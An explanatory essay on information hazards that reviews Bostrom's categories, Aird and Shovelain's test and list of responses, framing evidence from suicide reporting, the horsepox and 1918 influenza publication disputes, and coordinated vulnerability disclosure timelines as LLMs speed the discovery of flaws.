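# Options for handling information hazards, from publishing with caveats to not doing the research

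## What is an information hazard, and what can a researcher do about one?

An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could then cause harm or help someone to cause it. Examples include the genetic sequence of a lethal virus and a blueprint for a nuclear weapon. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term this way in *Information Hazards* (2011), and biologists and AI researchers have since adopted it. A researcher usually faces an information hazard when she has found something, or expects her next experiment to find something, and publishing it in the ordinary way might help a reader cause harm.

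Bostrom's definition is narrower than loose usage because it covers only true information. It leaves out a false claim that a poisonous drug is safe, even though such a claim can also kill people. The information only has to pose a risk, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology counts even if the technology later proves harmless, as Michael Aird pointed out in an explainer for Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on catastrophic risks. Aird prefers "potential information hazard" when nobody can yet give a specific reason to expect harm, because a term that applied to all biological research would not be useful to a biologist. He also notes that people often misread the term as meaning knowledge that harms the person who has it. Some information hazards do, as when learning the end of a film spoils it, but the ones that worry researchers mostly harm other people.

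Calling something an information hazard does not settle what to do about it. Bostrom catalogued the harms of knowledge without weighing them against its benefits. He thought that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard. Society may invest too little in information even after accounting for its dangers, and the dangers of ignorance are often greater.

### Details, ideas and attention

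Bostrom sorted hazards partly by how the information is conveyed. In a data hazard, the danger lies in specific details, such as the sequence of that virus. In an idea hazard, the general idea is enough. One example is the idea that nuclear fission could drive a bomb. A well-prepared physicist who heard it could work out the details, and the first successful bomb showed everyone else that the goal was within reach. A researcher can cut a sequence out of a paper and still publish something useful, but cutting every technical detail does not remove an idea hazard.

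Pointing out the most promising ways to do harm can create an attention hazard even if every fact involved is already in a library, because it shortens the search through an enormous number of possible methods. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qaida's Anthrax Program* documents a case. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote to his associate Muhammad Atif about a book on chemical and biological weapons. He said they had become aware of such weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing concern. The next month, after studying Western books and publications, the two men started a weapons programme on a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. This is one man's account of his own motives, and the programme was tiny, but evidence of an attention hazard is rarely more direct.

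People who study a danger often run into this problem because their results are warnings. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that large language models can help people with limited bioscience training match or outperform experts on computer-based biology tasks. Its impact statement classes this finding as an attention hazard. The researchers still published it, because they thought hiding the evidence would hold back governance and access controls, but they left out all operational detail.

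Concealing an idea badly can also draw attention to it, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, Peter Wright's "rather dull" book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom lists three further ways information can do harm. One is the evocation hazard, in which a vivid account of an event can set off reactions in a reader that a dry account would not.

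### When is the worry worth having?

Caution can make risks harder to assess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists information hazards, along with legal constraints and treaties, among the reasons why it is hard to measure how much AI adds to biological and chemical risk. Researchers often use harmless substitute tasks, such as synthesising medicines or growing low-risk bacteria, and the size of the real risk remains uncertain. Researchers therefore need a way to tell which findings call for caution.

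In February 2020, Aird and his colleague Justin Shovelain proposed a quick test and an ordered list of responses in a post on the forum LessWrong. The post is part of Convergence Analysis' series *Information hazards and downside risks*, which is meant to supply rules of thumb for handling such information. They wrote for individuals making decisions about their own work, and wanted the test to be quick because constant worry would be paralysing.

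The first step in the test is to consider the research subject. Aird and Shovelain think that few people will ever produce information that poses a catastrophic risk, but that those who research advanced technologies or catastrophic risks, or often think about them, have a real chance of doing so at some point. Researchers in unrelated fields, such as the history of medieval trade, can usually stop at this step.

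For everyone else, the next question is the information's potency, meaning how many people it could affect, how strongly and for how long. The fact that nuclear weapons are possible is highly potent, whereas what somebody ate for breakfast is not and can be shared freely.

If information is potent, the next step is to check its counterfactual rarity, meaning how few other people already have it or would soon get it even if the researcher never developed it or kept it to herself. Information tends to be rare when finding it takes specialised knowledge, when it is counterintuitive, or when few people have an incentive to look for it. A new way to engineer a virus could well be both potent and rare. Aird and Shovelain advise thinking carefully about the hazard in such cases and considering an information-related response, which is an action that affects whether or how people develop or spread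 the information. A virologist can ask the same questions about an experiment she has not yet run, although her answers will be rougher.

Potent information that is already widely known calls for a different response. The possibility of nuclear weapons has been public knowledge since 1945, and hiding it would achieve nothing today. Aird and Shovelain therefore turn to implementation-related responses, which make information harder to act on, such as controlling access to nuclear materials and promoting norms against building the weapons. The argument is that an obstacle is worth strengthening only if it still stands in somebody's way.

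By the mid-1960s, much of the work of designing a nuclear weapon could be done from unclassified sources. The National Security Archive (2025) has released newly declassified information on the Nth Country Experiment, a secret project that began at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in the spring of 1964. Using only such sources, a handful of young, trained physicists produced a design for a "credible nuclear weapon" in three years, though they did not build anything. Building a weapon also requires fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction, which is far easier to guard than an idea. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* describes how this material is guarded by securing and tracking stocks, and through international safeguards by which the International Atomic Energy Agency tries to ensure that countries do not divert it from peaceful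 uses.

The same distinction applies to information that does good. Nearly everyone knows they should wash their hands, so in many places another leaflet about it helps little, but clean water may help a great deal.

### Rare for whom?

Counterfactual rarity depends on who is likely to misuse a finding, so one that a dozen laboratories already share can still be rare in this sense. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) explain that if the likely misusers are few and highly sophisticated, publishing an easily made discovery gives them little, since they probably have it or will soon find it, and may help defenders. If the likely misusers are many and unskilled, the same discovery may be the one step they could not have taken alone. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) reach a similar conclusion about AI research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*,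 where the people who gain most from a publication can apply it but could not have discovered it themselves.

Shevlane and Dafoe use a concept close to counterfactual rarity, which they call counterfactual possession, meaning that the attacker would obtain the knowledge even without the publication. Unlike Aird and Shovelain, they would not let a researcher consider that another group will soon publish the same result. If every group reasons like that, every group publishes, and the prediction comes true because they acted on it. They think a researcher should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This objection is good where the members of a field could plausibly hold back together, but weaker where a rival has no intention of waiting, because a researcher who withholds alone gives up the benefits and prevents very little.

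The test works least well for attention hazards. Bostrom calls it a mistake to suppose that discussing an idea can do no further harm once the idea is public. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, applies this to footnotes, where each citation of a dangerous public detail looks nearly harmless but the citations together make the detail accessible to everyone. A researcher who checked only whether the detail was already in the literature would miss this. Aird and Shovelain partly address the problem by suggesting that researchers also compare the information with Bostrom's types of hazard, and they use the attention hazard as their example.

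Judging potency also takes care. Many harmful projects need several pieces of information, and Lewis and colleagues argue that the piece hardest to discover carries the greatest hazard, because it removes the most difficulty. That piece may be a striking experimental result, but it may also be an innovation with broad applications or the unwritten know-how for performing a technique. The hazard can also grow after publication if the technique it depends on becomes cheap, so a researcher has to estimate the future hazard as well as the present one. When she is unsure, Lewis and colleagues lean towards caution, arguing that underestimating a hazard is usually worse than overestimating it. They add that information clarifying the size of a hazard is very valuable.

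### The nine responses

Suppose that a finding has come through as both potent and rare. Aird and Shovelain then offer nine information-related responses, arranged roughly from the least extreme to the most extreme:

1. Share the information, or go ahead and develop it, having judged the risks low enough for the benefits.
2. Develop the information but hold it back, either for good or until a later decision.
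3. Think more about the risks, while the work goes on or before it does.
4. Frame the information so as to influence how people use it and whom it reaches.
5. Share a subset of the information, the part that does more good than harm (partial release).
6. Share it with a subset of people whom the researcher has chosen (a restricted audience).
7. Avoid developing or sharing the information at all; not developing it is abstaining.
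8. Monitor whether others may develop or share it, and perhaps warn them or tell the authorities.
9. Make it less likely that others develop or share it, for example by deleting one's own research notes or steering people away from the books and concepts that led to it.

The list mixes different things. Thinking more about the risks is partly a way of choosing among the other responses. Monitoring and discouragement concern other people's work, where the researcher has less authority and may know less. It is also odd that "develop but hold back" comes second, since a researcher who keeps the whole result to herself withholds more than one who publishes half of it.

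Aird and Shovelain describe two more responses that could arguably count as either information-related or implementation-related. The first is to develop countermeasures, which prevent or limit the harm. A vaccine looks implementation-related because it limits the harm from a virus whatever an attacker knows, but making it may require someone to develop and share the dangerous knowledge. The second is to make the groups that might discover or use the information more altruistic or more capable. This could count as either type because a better-run laboratory may both publish more carefully and act more responsibly on what it knows.

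Aird and Shovelain called their ordering very approximate, and it is open to dispute whether the options form a single scale at all. Their list is also incomplete. Bostrom had already mentioned insuring against some information risks, and he recommended giving people more information when the danger lies in partial knowledge. A researcher might also combine responses, for example by continuing her own work very cautiously while watching for others who are close to the same result and building a countermeasure. Aird and Shovelain did not give a rule for choosing the right response in a given case. They left that to future work, and they expected organisations to need a modified version of the scheme.

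### Publication is hard to undo

They briefly make the important point that a researcher can often move from one response to another later, especially if she began with a cautious one. She can show a result to five colleagues now and publish it in a journal next year. Once it is published, she can't restrict it to those colleagues again, because readers have copied it and other researchers have started to build on it. Esvelt observes that it takes just one well-meaning scientist to release a technological hazard irretrievably.

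An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this asymmetry can matter. Suppose publishing a finding brings 10 units of benefit if it is harmless and 200 units of harm if it is not, and the researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that it is harmful. Publishing immediately has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 = −0.5. Suppose instead that she waits while colleagues examine the finding, which reduces the benefit to 9 units, and assume for simplicity that they can reliably tell whether it is harmful. Because she can still decide not to publish, and does so only if the finding is harmless, her expected value rises to 0.95 × 9 = 8.55.

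By the same arithmetic, waiting is the worse choice if the possible harm is only 10 units, because publishing at once is then worth 9.5 − 0.5 = 9. If the colleagues can learn nothing from their examination, the researcher faces the same decision as before and has lost one unit of benefit. Starting cautiously is therefore better when the possible harm is large compared with the benefit lost by delaying and somebody uses the time to find something out.

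Irreversibility is a bigger problem when several people hold the same finding. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that if several well-meaning agents each act on their own judgement alone, one of them will act more often than is optimal. They call this the unilateralist's curse. In publication, the most optimistic member of the group in effect decides for everyone, and the others cannot undo the publication.

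Withholding is not perfectly reversible either. Deleted notes may be unrecoverable, and the chance to decide quietly may be lost. Lewis and colleagues warn that imposing secrecy late can be counterproductive, since a public dispute over whether a result should have been published draws attention to it and shows bad actors which approaches experts fear. That is a reason to be cautious from the start of a project, when few people know of the work, rather than only just before publication.

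Research withheld as an initial precaution can also stay secret permanently, simply because nobody revisits the decision. As a small remedy, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) requires anyone who restricts a piece of research to write down a date or condition on which they will consider releasing it more widely.

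## When is it enough to publish with caveats or careful wording?

The mildest response to a potent and rare finding is to publish it anyway, after deciding that the benefits outweigh the risks. The resulting paper may look just like one whose authors never worried. The important difference is how carefully the researchers weighed the risk beforehand and whether anyone else helped them.

Esvelt writes that before he and his colleagues published a CRISPR-based design for a gene drive, which spreads an engineered change through a wild population, they consulted experts from several fields. The experts agreed that it would be hard to misuse, because a gene drive spreads slowly, over generations, sequencing detects it easily, and a later gene drive can overwrite it. They also agreed that people deserve an early say in research that will alter ecosystems they share. Giving specific reasons like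 these is better than only asserting that the benefits exceed the risks, because outsiders can check and dispute the reasons.

A researcher who is less comfortable can still publish everything but take care over how she presents it and who it reaches. Aird and Shovelain call this "framing".

### What framing can change

Suppose an engineer finds that a common sensor in water-treatment plants gives false readings in cold weather. She could open her paper with an imagined attack on a town's water supply and send a press release to newspapers. Or she could describe the problem as a calibration fault, spend most of the paper on how operators can detect and correct it, and publish in a journal that operators read. Both papers disclose the same fault, but the second is less likely to reach someone looking for a way to hurt people, and less likely to give them the idea if it does reach them.

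Dry language reduces the evocation hazard that comes with a vivid account. Publishing in a specialist outlet and not issuing a press release reduce the attention hazard. Leaving out any description of misuse can reduce an idea hazard, if readers would not have thought of the misuse themselves. A summary of writing on information hazards by Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, includes the argument that seeing how something could be misused in principle may be much harder than the later steps that make the danger real. If so, leaving readers to take that first step themselves puts a real obstacle in their way, though a small one for experts.

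Researchers already choose how to publicise their results for practical and commercial reasons. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, point out that researchers do not invest equally in media campaigns for every publication, and that they select which results to bring to which audiences. Asking a laboratory to skip the press release for one paper is therefore a fairly modest request. Skipping it also partly follows the advice of Lewis and colleagues to disclose information in the way that most disadvantages bad actors.

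Framing does not reduce a data hazard. A genetic sequence works the same way whether the text around it discusses vaccines or weapons, and a reader who wants the sequence can skip that text. A researcher can check for this problem by imagining her paper with only its methods and data. If those still worry her, rewriting the introduction will not help.

### The evidence from suicide reporting

Deliberate misuse of research is too rare for anyone to measure whether a cautiously worded paper prevents it. The best measurements of the effects of framing come from journalism, where researchers have studied for decades how news coverage of suicide affects later suicides. They call the harmful effect of coverage the Werther effect, and the protective effect of stories about people who come through a suicidal crisis the Papageno effect.

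Reviews of this research mostly find a link between media coverage and suicidal behaviour. *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention* (Sisask and Värnik, 2012) examined 56 articles, most of which supported the link, though the review warned of reporting bias. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021) reviewed 108 papers and concluded that the vast majority point to a causal relationship, in which both the quantity and the quality of coverage play a part.

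The best-known attempt to change newspaper coverage of suicide took place in Vienna, where suicides on the subway rose in the mid-1980s while newspapers reported them dramatically. In 1987 suicide researchers issued guidelines asking journalists for restraint. The newspapers changed their coverage, and the number of suicides and attempts on the subway fell sharply in the second half of the year. This suggests the guidelines helped, but they were issued at a peak, and unusually high counts tend to fall even without intervention. The newspapers also ran fewer and less prominent stories, so the effect of wording can't be separated from the effect of reduced coverage.

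*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 studies from 11 countries that compared the periods before and after the release of guidelines. Fourteen of the studies measured whether journalists followed the recommendations. For each recommendation, the researchers calculated a risk ratio by dividing the share of news items that complied after the release by the share that complied before. A ratio of 1.33 means that the compliant share rose by a third.

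| Recommendation | Studies | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Educate the public with accurate facts | 13 | 1.56 (1.30–1.88) |
| Do not describe the method | 12 | 1.33 (1.15–1.53) |
| Do not reduce the reason to a single factor | 10 | 1.16 (1.02–1.33) |
| Do not sensationalise, romanticise or normalise | 11 | 1.12 (0.98–1.29) |
| No sensational language in headlines | 12 | 1.06 (0.99–1.13) |
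| No photographs, recordings or links | 11 | 0.99 (0.94–1.04) |

The change in what journalists included was clearer than the change in their tone. The first three rows show an improvement that chance alone is unlikely to explain, though small studies with favourable results may account for part of the third. The two rows about sensational language show smaller changes that could be due to chance. Leaving out the method, one of the clearest improvements, is closer to partial release than to framing in the sense used here, because the journalist withholds a detail. Much of what the guidelines achieved came from omitting details, although they are often cited as proof that careful wording works.

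Only three studies measured suicides, one from Austria and two from Canada. Together they gave an incidence rate ratio of 0.97, meaning the suicide rate was 3% lower after the guidelines than before. The confidence interval ran from 0.84 to 1.11, so the data fit anything from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. Scotti Requena and colleagues conclude that guidelines are unlikely to do harm. That is plausible, but more because of what people know about harmful coverage than because of this interval.

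The three studies' results also differed far more than chance would explain, which the average doesn't show. Austria had the largest reduction, most evident in regions where the media worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines. Results were weaker in Canada, where some journalists opposed the guidelines. The regional pattern in Austria is better evidence than the subway figures, because a national change in the economy or in psychiatric care would not obviously have a larger effect where newspapers cooperated. It is still not proof, because the Austrian data compare 17 years before the guidelines with 18 years after, when much else can change, and regions with cooperative newspapers may differ in other ways. All 15 studies compared whole populations before and after, without random assignment, and several of the reviewers had worked on the original studies.

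Scientists can apply the evidence on suicide coverage mainly to evocation hazards, less to attention hazards, and hardly at all to data hazards. Suicide coverage does harm by influencing vulnerable readers who might otherwise not have acted, and tone and prominence ought to matter most for such readers. Someone who already wants to build a weapon is looking for instructions, and no one has shown that a paper's tone discourages him.

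### The 1918 influenza papers

In 2005 scientists used genetic material from preserved lung tissue to reconstruct the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. Nelson's *Engineered Pathogens* gives the pandemic's estimated death toll as 50 to 100 million and says the reconstruction provided valuable insight into the virus's biology. The work was controversial because the methods and the complete genome became openly available, so someone might one day recreate the virus and release it, by accident or on purpose.

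The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government on research that could be misused, reviewed the work shortly before publication. The board supported publication, and at its request the researchers added a passage explaining that the work was important for public health and that they had carried it out safely.

The passage addressed questions that a worried member of the public might ask, such as why anyone would do this and whether it could escape from the laboratory. It did not make misuse harder, since the genome and the methods remained available. The case for publishing had to rest on the board's judgement that the scientific and medical benefits were worth the risk, and the added text did not affect whether that judgement was right. A review that can only add a paragraph does not reduce a data hazard, although this board also had the option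 of advising against publication.

### The horsepox dispute

The horsepox case is a harder test of the same option, because the researchers argued that the hazard was already public. Ryan Noyce and David Evans, virologists at the University of Alberta, assembled a horsepox virus from synthetic DNA with funding from Tonix, a company that hoped to turn it into a smallpox vaccine. Horsepox does not cause disease in people, but it is closely related to the smallpox virus. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before a global campaign eradicated it, and hardly anyone is immune to it today.

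News of the experiment came out long before the paper did. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), Evans discussed it at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in November 2016, Tonix issued a press release in March 2017, and the journal *Science* reported it to a wide readership that July. Two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018. The paper added the details to an idea that was already public, so no wording in it could have undone any idea hazard.

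The horsepox paper did contain a caveat. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, quotes its conclusion, where the researchers called their work "clearly an example of dual-use research", meaning research that can be used for good or harm, and acknowledged that it posed significant challenges for public health authorities. This is candid, but it would only confirm to someone hoping to make smallpox that the paper was relevant.

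Noyce and Evans defended the decision later that year in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*. They argued that skilled researchers in many countries could already learn what they needed from earlier publications, without step-by-step instructions. They added that the work remains difficult and takes advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. Four Canadian federal agencies had evaluated the paper at their request, and the agencies' comments guided the final version.

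The two halves of this defence are hard to reconcile, because if the work is difficult, an account of how one team did it saves the next team some trouble, even if every underlying technique was already in print. Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist on the WHO's smallpox research committee, as saying of the publication, "There are things in this paper that I wouldn't know how to do". Some virologists told reporters that they saw no major technical advance. Inglesby replied that even if they were right, it was ill-advised to gather the full details of the synthesis in one manuscript.

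In *Horsepox synthesis*, Gregory Lewis (2018) raised another objection by asking whether the experiment was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist out of 100 goes ahead with work that should be left alone. This possibility weakens the defence that others could have done the same. If many laboratories had the knowledge and none had published such a synthesis, their restraint may have been doing some good until one team ended it. Some misusers are also less capable than those laboratories. According to an argument that Nonlinear collected, a typical criminal or terrorist may get an insight from someone else that he would not have reached alone.

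Specialists disagree about how much the paper helped such a person. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall concluded in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus* that experiments of this kind would remain technically challenging even after publication, which limits misuse by some types of malicious actor. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, a history of the rules on checking orders for synthetic DNA, people had considered the synthesis of such viruses infeasible, and many molecular biologists could carry out the published protocol. Both views can be right if the paper made little difference to complete novices or to the leading poxvirus laboratories, and the most difference to trained biologists in between. For that middle group, the claim that the paper revealed nothing new looks too strong.

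The benefits were also weaker than they had seemed. Seth Lederman of Tonix, a co-author of the paper, told NPR (KPBS, 2018) that he would not have been interested in synthesising horsepox had he known that a natural sample was available. According to the same report, Evans had tracked one down at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014. Inglesby writes that the CDC would have been willing to share it. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found that the claimed vaccine benefits rested on a weak scientific foundation and an even weaker business case. Noyce and Evans disclosed that they were paid consultants for Tonix and co-inventors on related patent applications. This does not prove bad faith, but it suggests that disinterested outsiders should have helped to weigh the benefits before the work began, when they could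 have asked whether an existing sample would do.

Esvelt suggested that the team could have published the vaccine results without mentioning where the virus came from. Inglesby thought that studying horsepox as a vaccine did not require publishing the synthesis. Unlike the caveat, both proposals would have kept useful information from someone seeking to misuse it, by leaving out part of the work.

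### Who else will tell the story?

A researcher can word a paper carefully without needing permission or a secure archive. Because she still publishes the full result, other scientists can check it, repeat it and build defences on it. She also avoids a risk of stronger restrictions. Whittlestone and Ovadya worry that less openness in AI could concentrate control over advances in a few wealthy research groups and nations.

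But a researcher controls only the wording of her own paper. Journalists choose their own headlines, companies issue their own press releases, and a reader can copy a method without the paragraph that urged restraint. Esvelt thinks news coverage was the main way the horsepox work spread. Specialists already knew that such viruses could be made, since other teams had assembled far larger genomes, but most people would not have made the connection until news articles explained it. The Austrian guidelines had an advantage because they applied to the journalists who wrote the final text. A researcher who wants others to keep her framing might therefore do better to brief the likely reporters than to refine her conclusion, although approaching them about an obscure result could create the interest she hopes to avoid.

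Muted wording can also hide a warning from the people who need it. The engineer with the faulty sensor has failed if operators mistake her paper for a routine calibration note and do nothing. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that after the horsepox paper, the federal government and the companies that make synthetic DNA began considering how to strengthen their checks on orders. A duller paper might not have had that effect. Inglesby refuses to count this kind of benefit in the experiment's favour, because the same argument would let anyone create a new pandemic risk to show that one exists. He is right about the decision to run an experiment, but once the result exists, the researcher still has to make the danger clear to the people who can reduce it. In an open publication, every reader sees the same warning, so she cannot make it clearer to defenders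 without making it clearer to everyone else.

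## What does delaying publication achieve?

If careful wording cannot make a finding safe, the researcher can publish it later. Waiting can give people time to build a countermeasure. Microsoft's Paraphrase Project, for example, delayed publishing a weakness in the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA until suppliers had a fix. When nobody knows how dangerous a finding is, waiting also allows time for further tests or outside advice that might settle the question. A researcher may also hold work back indefinitely, without waiting for any particular event.

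Waiting for a defence is the easiest kind of delay to manage, because people can check whether the defence is ready. A risk assessment can always go on longer, so the researcher should decide in advance which results would reassure her.

Delaying publication helps only if somebody uses the time to build a defence or learn something. Otherwise it mostly postpones both the harm and the benefits. Whittlestone and Ovadya argue that a delay in releasing AI technology might still make a substantial difference if it allows time to build defences against misuse, even though another group may well release the same technology anyway.

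### How long does a finding stay unknown?

The researcher doesn't fully control the length of the interval, because someone else may find the same result. Suppose that others rediscover it at random moments, at an average rate of r times a year. In any short stretch of time the chance of a rediscovery is r multiplied by the length of the stretch, so the probability that the result is still unknown after t years is e^(−rt). Adding up that probability over a planned delay of T years gives the expected time for which the result stays unknown:

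∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt = (1 − e^(−rT))/r

If rediscoveries occur an average of once every two years (r = 0.5), a planned delay of one year keeps the result secret for about 0.79 years on average, or a little over nine months. The table shows the expected number of days for other values.

| Planned delay | r = 0.5 a year | r = 2 a year | r = 6 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 29 | 28 | 24 |
| 90 days | 85 | 71 | 47 |
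| 1 year | 287 | 158 | 61 |

Rediscovery takes little secrecy away from short delays but can take most of it from long ones. At six rediscoveries a year, extending a delay from 90 days to a year adds only about 14 days of expected secrecy, while readers wait another 275 days for the result. Expected secrecy never exceeds 1/r, where r is the yearly rate of rediscovery, however long the delay. That limit is two years in the first column and two months in the last.

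The model assumes a constant rate of rediscovery, which is unlikely because the rate rises when research tools improve or when a hint shows others where to look. It also omits leaks, although one can roughly include them by adding their rate to r. It treats all rediscoveries alike, but a defender who finds the result and reports it privately does no damage, whereas an attacker who finds it and stays silent leaves the researcher waiting while the people at risk remain uninformed. Above all, the formula measures how long secrecy lasts but not how valuable that time is. Nine months of secrecy are worth a lot if a defence takes six months to build, but very little if it takes ten years.

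### How coordinated disclosure works

Computer security has by far the most experience with deliberate delay. Researchers there look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use to break into a system or damage it. The usual way to handle one is coordinated vulnerability disclosure:

1. The researcher confirms the flaw and reports it privately to the company or volunteers who maintain the software, with a suggested correction if she has one.
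2. She names a date on which she will publish.
3. The maintainers reproduce the flaw and write a correction, called a patch. Everyone involved keeps the details private in the meantime, under what they call an embargo.
4. If the maintainers don't reply, she can ask an outside coordinator to reach them.
5. The maintainers release the patch. She may then wait a few weeks for users to install it before she publishes the technical details.

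*Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic's policy for reporting flaws that its models find, shows how much judgement these steps still require. Anthropic may allow 14 more days if the maintainers are making progress. If attackers are already using the flaw, it aims to publish after seven days, because secrecy then mostly keeps victims from protecting themselves.

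A publication deadline gives vendors a reason to hurry, which they lack if the flaw stays secret until they fix it. However, it also commits the researcher to publishing a flaw that may still be open. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used software for serious flaws, adopted deadlines after its researchers had tried working without them. According to Project Zero (2019), they had let vendors set the timing for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months while some never came.

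Independent evidence suggests that publication makes vendors release patches faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from the CERT Coordination Center, which passes reports of flaws to vendors, and from the security website SecurityFocus. It estimated that disclosure raised the probability of a patch being released at any given moment, if none had been released already, by nearly two and a half times. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster. These are observational data, and disclosed flaws may differ from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure, but the effect is large.

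Faster patches also carry a risk, because a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang counted attacks on decoy computers. When a vendor patched a flaw that the public had not known about, attacks on it spiked and then gradually declined. Attackers probably compare the software before and after the patch to find the flaw, then target users who have not updated. Delaying the full technical details until some time after the patch is meant to protect those users, but it can't help much if attackers have already learned about the flaw from the patch.

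### The DNS flaw of 2008

In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. An attacker could exploit it to send people to false sites. Many vendors' products shared the flaw, so a patch from one vendor would have exposed the others' customers. Kaminsky and the vendors worked on patches in secret for months and released them together on 8 July. He then asked other researchers not to speculate publicly about the details until he presented them at a conference on 6 August, to give operators time to install the patches.

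The second part of this plan failed. On 21 July another researcher, Thomas Dullien, published a nearly correct guess. A security company that already knew the details then posted a confirmation, apparently by accident. It took the post down, but copies had spread, and attack code was public within days. Operators got 13 of the planned 29 days.

The flaw had stayed secret while only a small group knew it existed. Once the patches were out, every capable researcher knew roughly where to look, and the rate of rediscovery jumped. Kaminsky's delay had still achieved its more valuable result, because patches were available before the details were public. A researcher planning a delay can follow the same order, but should expect the secret to become easier to discover as soon as a defence is visible.

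### How well have deadlines worked?

By July 2025 Project Zero had recorded 2,131 reports under its 90-day deadline and had published only 95 of them before users could get a patch, so it counts 95.5% as fixed in time. In February 2015 the team began allowing 14 extra days for a patch that was nearly ready. Of the 1,927 reports since then, vendors fixed 1,629 (about 85%) within 90 days and another 238 within the extra 14, for a total of 96.9%. The team made an exception and extended the deadline in only 10 cases, including Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors, for which it allowed 216 days.

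These are very good results, though they don't show how fast vendors would have been without a deadline. Better evidence comes from one vendor that responded 40% faster over seven years in which Project Zero kept reporting flaws in the same product. This improvement may have come partly from delaying work on other reports, since the team acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline.

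Deadlines still seem to work for large vendors. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of the team's recent reports, includes 46 from 2026 whose 90-day deadlines had passed by 3 November that year. Vendors had closed 37 (80%) on time, though the sample is too small to distinguish that rate from 85%. They had closed three late, and six were still open, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

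The list comes from a trial that Willis (2025) announced for Project Zero in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the vendor, the product and the deadline, but no details of the flaw. Companies that build the vendor's software into their own products can then also use the delay to prepare for a patch. The announcement creates a small attention hazard. The team judged it negligible because all complex software contains flaws, so an attacker learns almost nothing from hearing that someone has found one in a given product.

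### Has AI shortened the useful interval?

Project Zero changed its terms in November 2026. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team will publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. This period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The team no longer allows the 14 extra days or waits 30 days after a patch. A few exceptions remain, such as flaws that attackers are already using.

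Her first reason is that large language models (LLMs) help attackers find flaws, which makes it more likely that somebody else will discover the same flaw during the embargo. Her second is that LLMs help attackers work backwards from a patch to an attack, so quickly that Silvanovich considers assuming no delay between the two "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". On that assumption, waiting for users to install a patch before publishing the details creates a false sense of secrecy.

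Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's disclosure period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, for reports made from January 2027. One reason it gave was that different people increasingly find the same flaw independently. Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic will still wait after a patch, for 30 days instead of 45. The two teams see the same trend and thus disagree about whether a delay after the patch still protects anybody.

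Neither announcement gives a measured rate of rediscovery. The closest figure is an estimate by a developer of Samba, a widely used program for sharing files between computers. In *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) wrote that "maybe a third" of the valid security flaws reported to Samba arrive more than once. He was replying to an account of independent groups using LLMs to find the same flaws within a single embargo.

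Bagnall gives no period for his estimate that a third of flaws are found twice. If the second finds all came within 90 days, the rate r is about 1.6 a year, and a planned delay of 90 days yields about 74 days of secrecy on average. The true loss could be larger, because the estimate covers only people who reported what they found, and attackers do not. Still, the other two thirds of flaws had no second report, so a delay can preserve a good deal of secrecy.

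An embargo can fail early if the fix is already public, because secrecy then depends on nobody working out what the fix is for. This happened with a Linux vulnerability in May 2026. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026) describes how Hyunwoo Kim followed the usual Linux practice of posting a fix openly while telling only a closed list of engineers why it mattered. Somebody else noticed the change, worked out what it meant and said so publicly. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports that the embargo was meant to last until 12 May but ended on 7 May, before the full set of patches had arrived. People could read patches this way long before LLMs, as the 2008 case shows, so a single episode can't establish how much difference AI has made.

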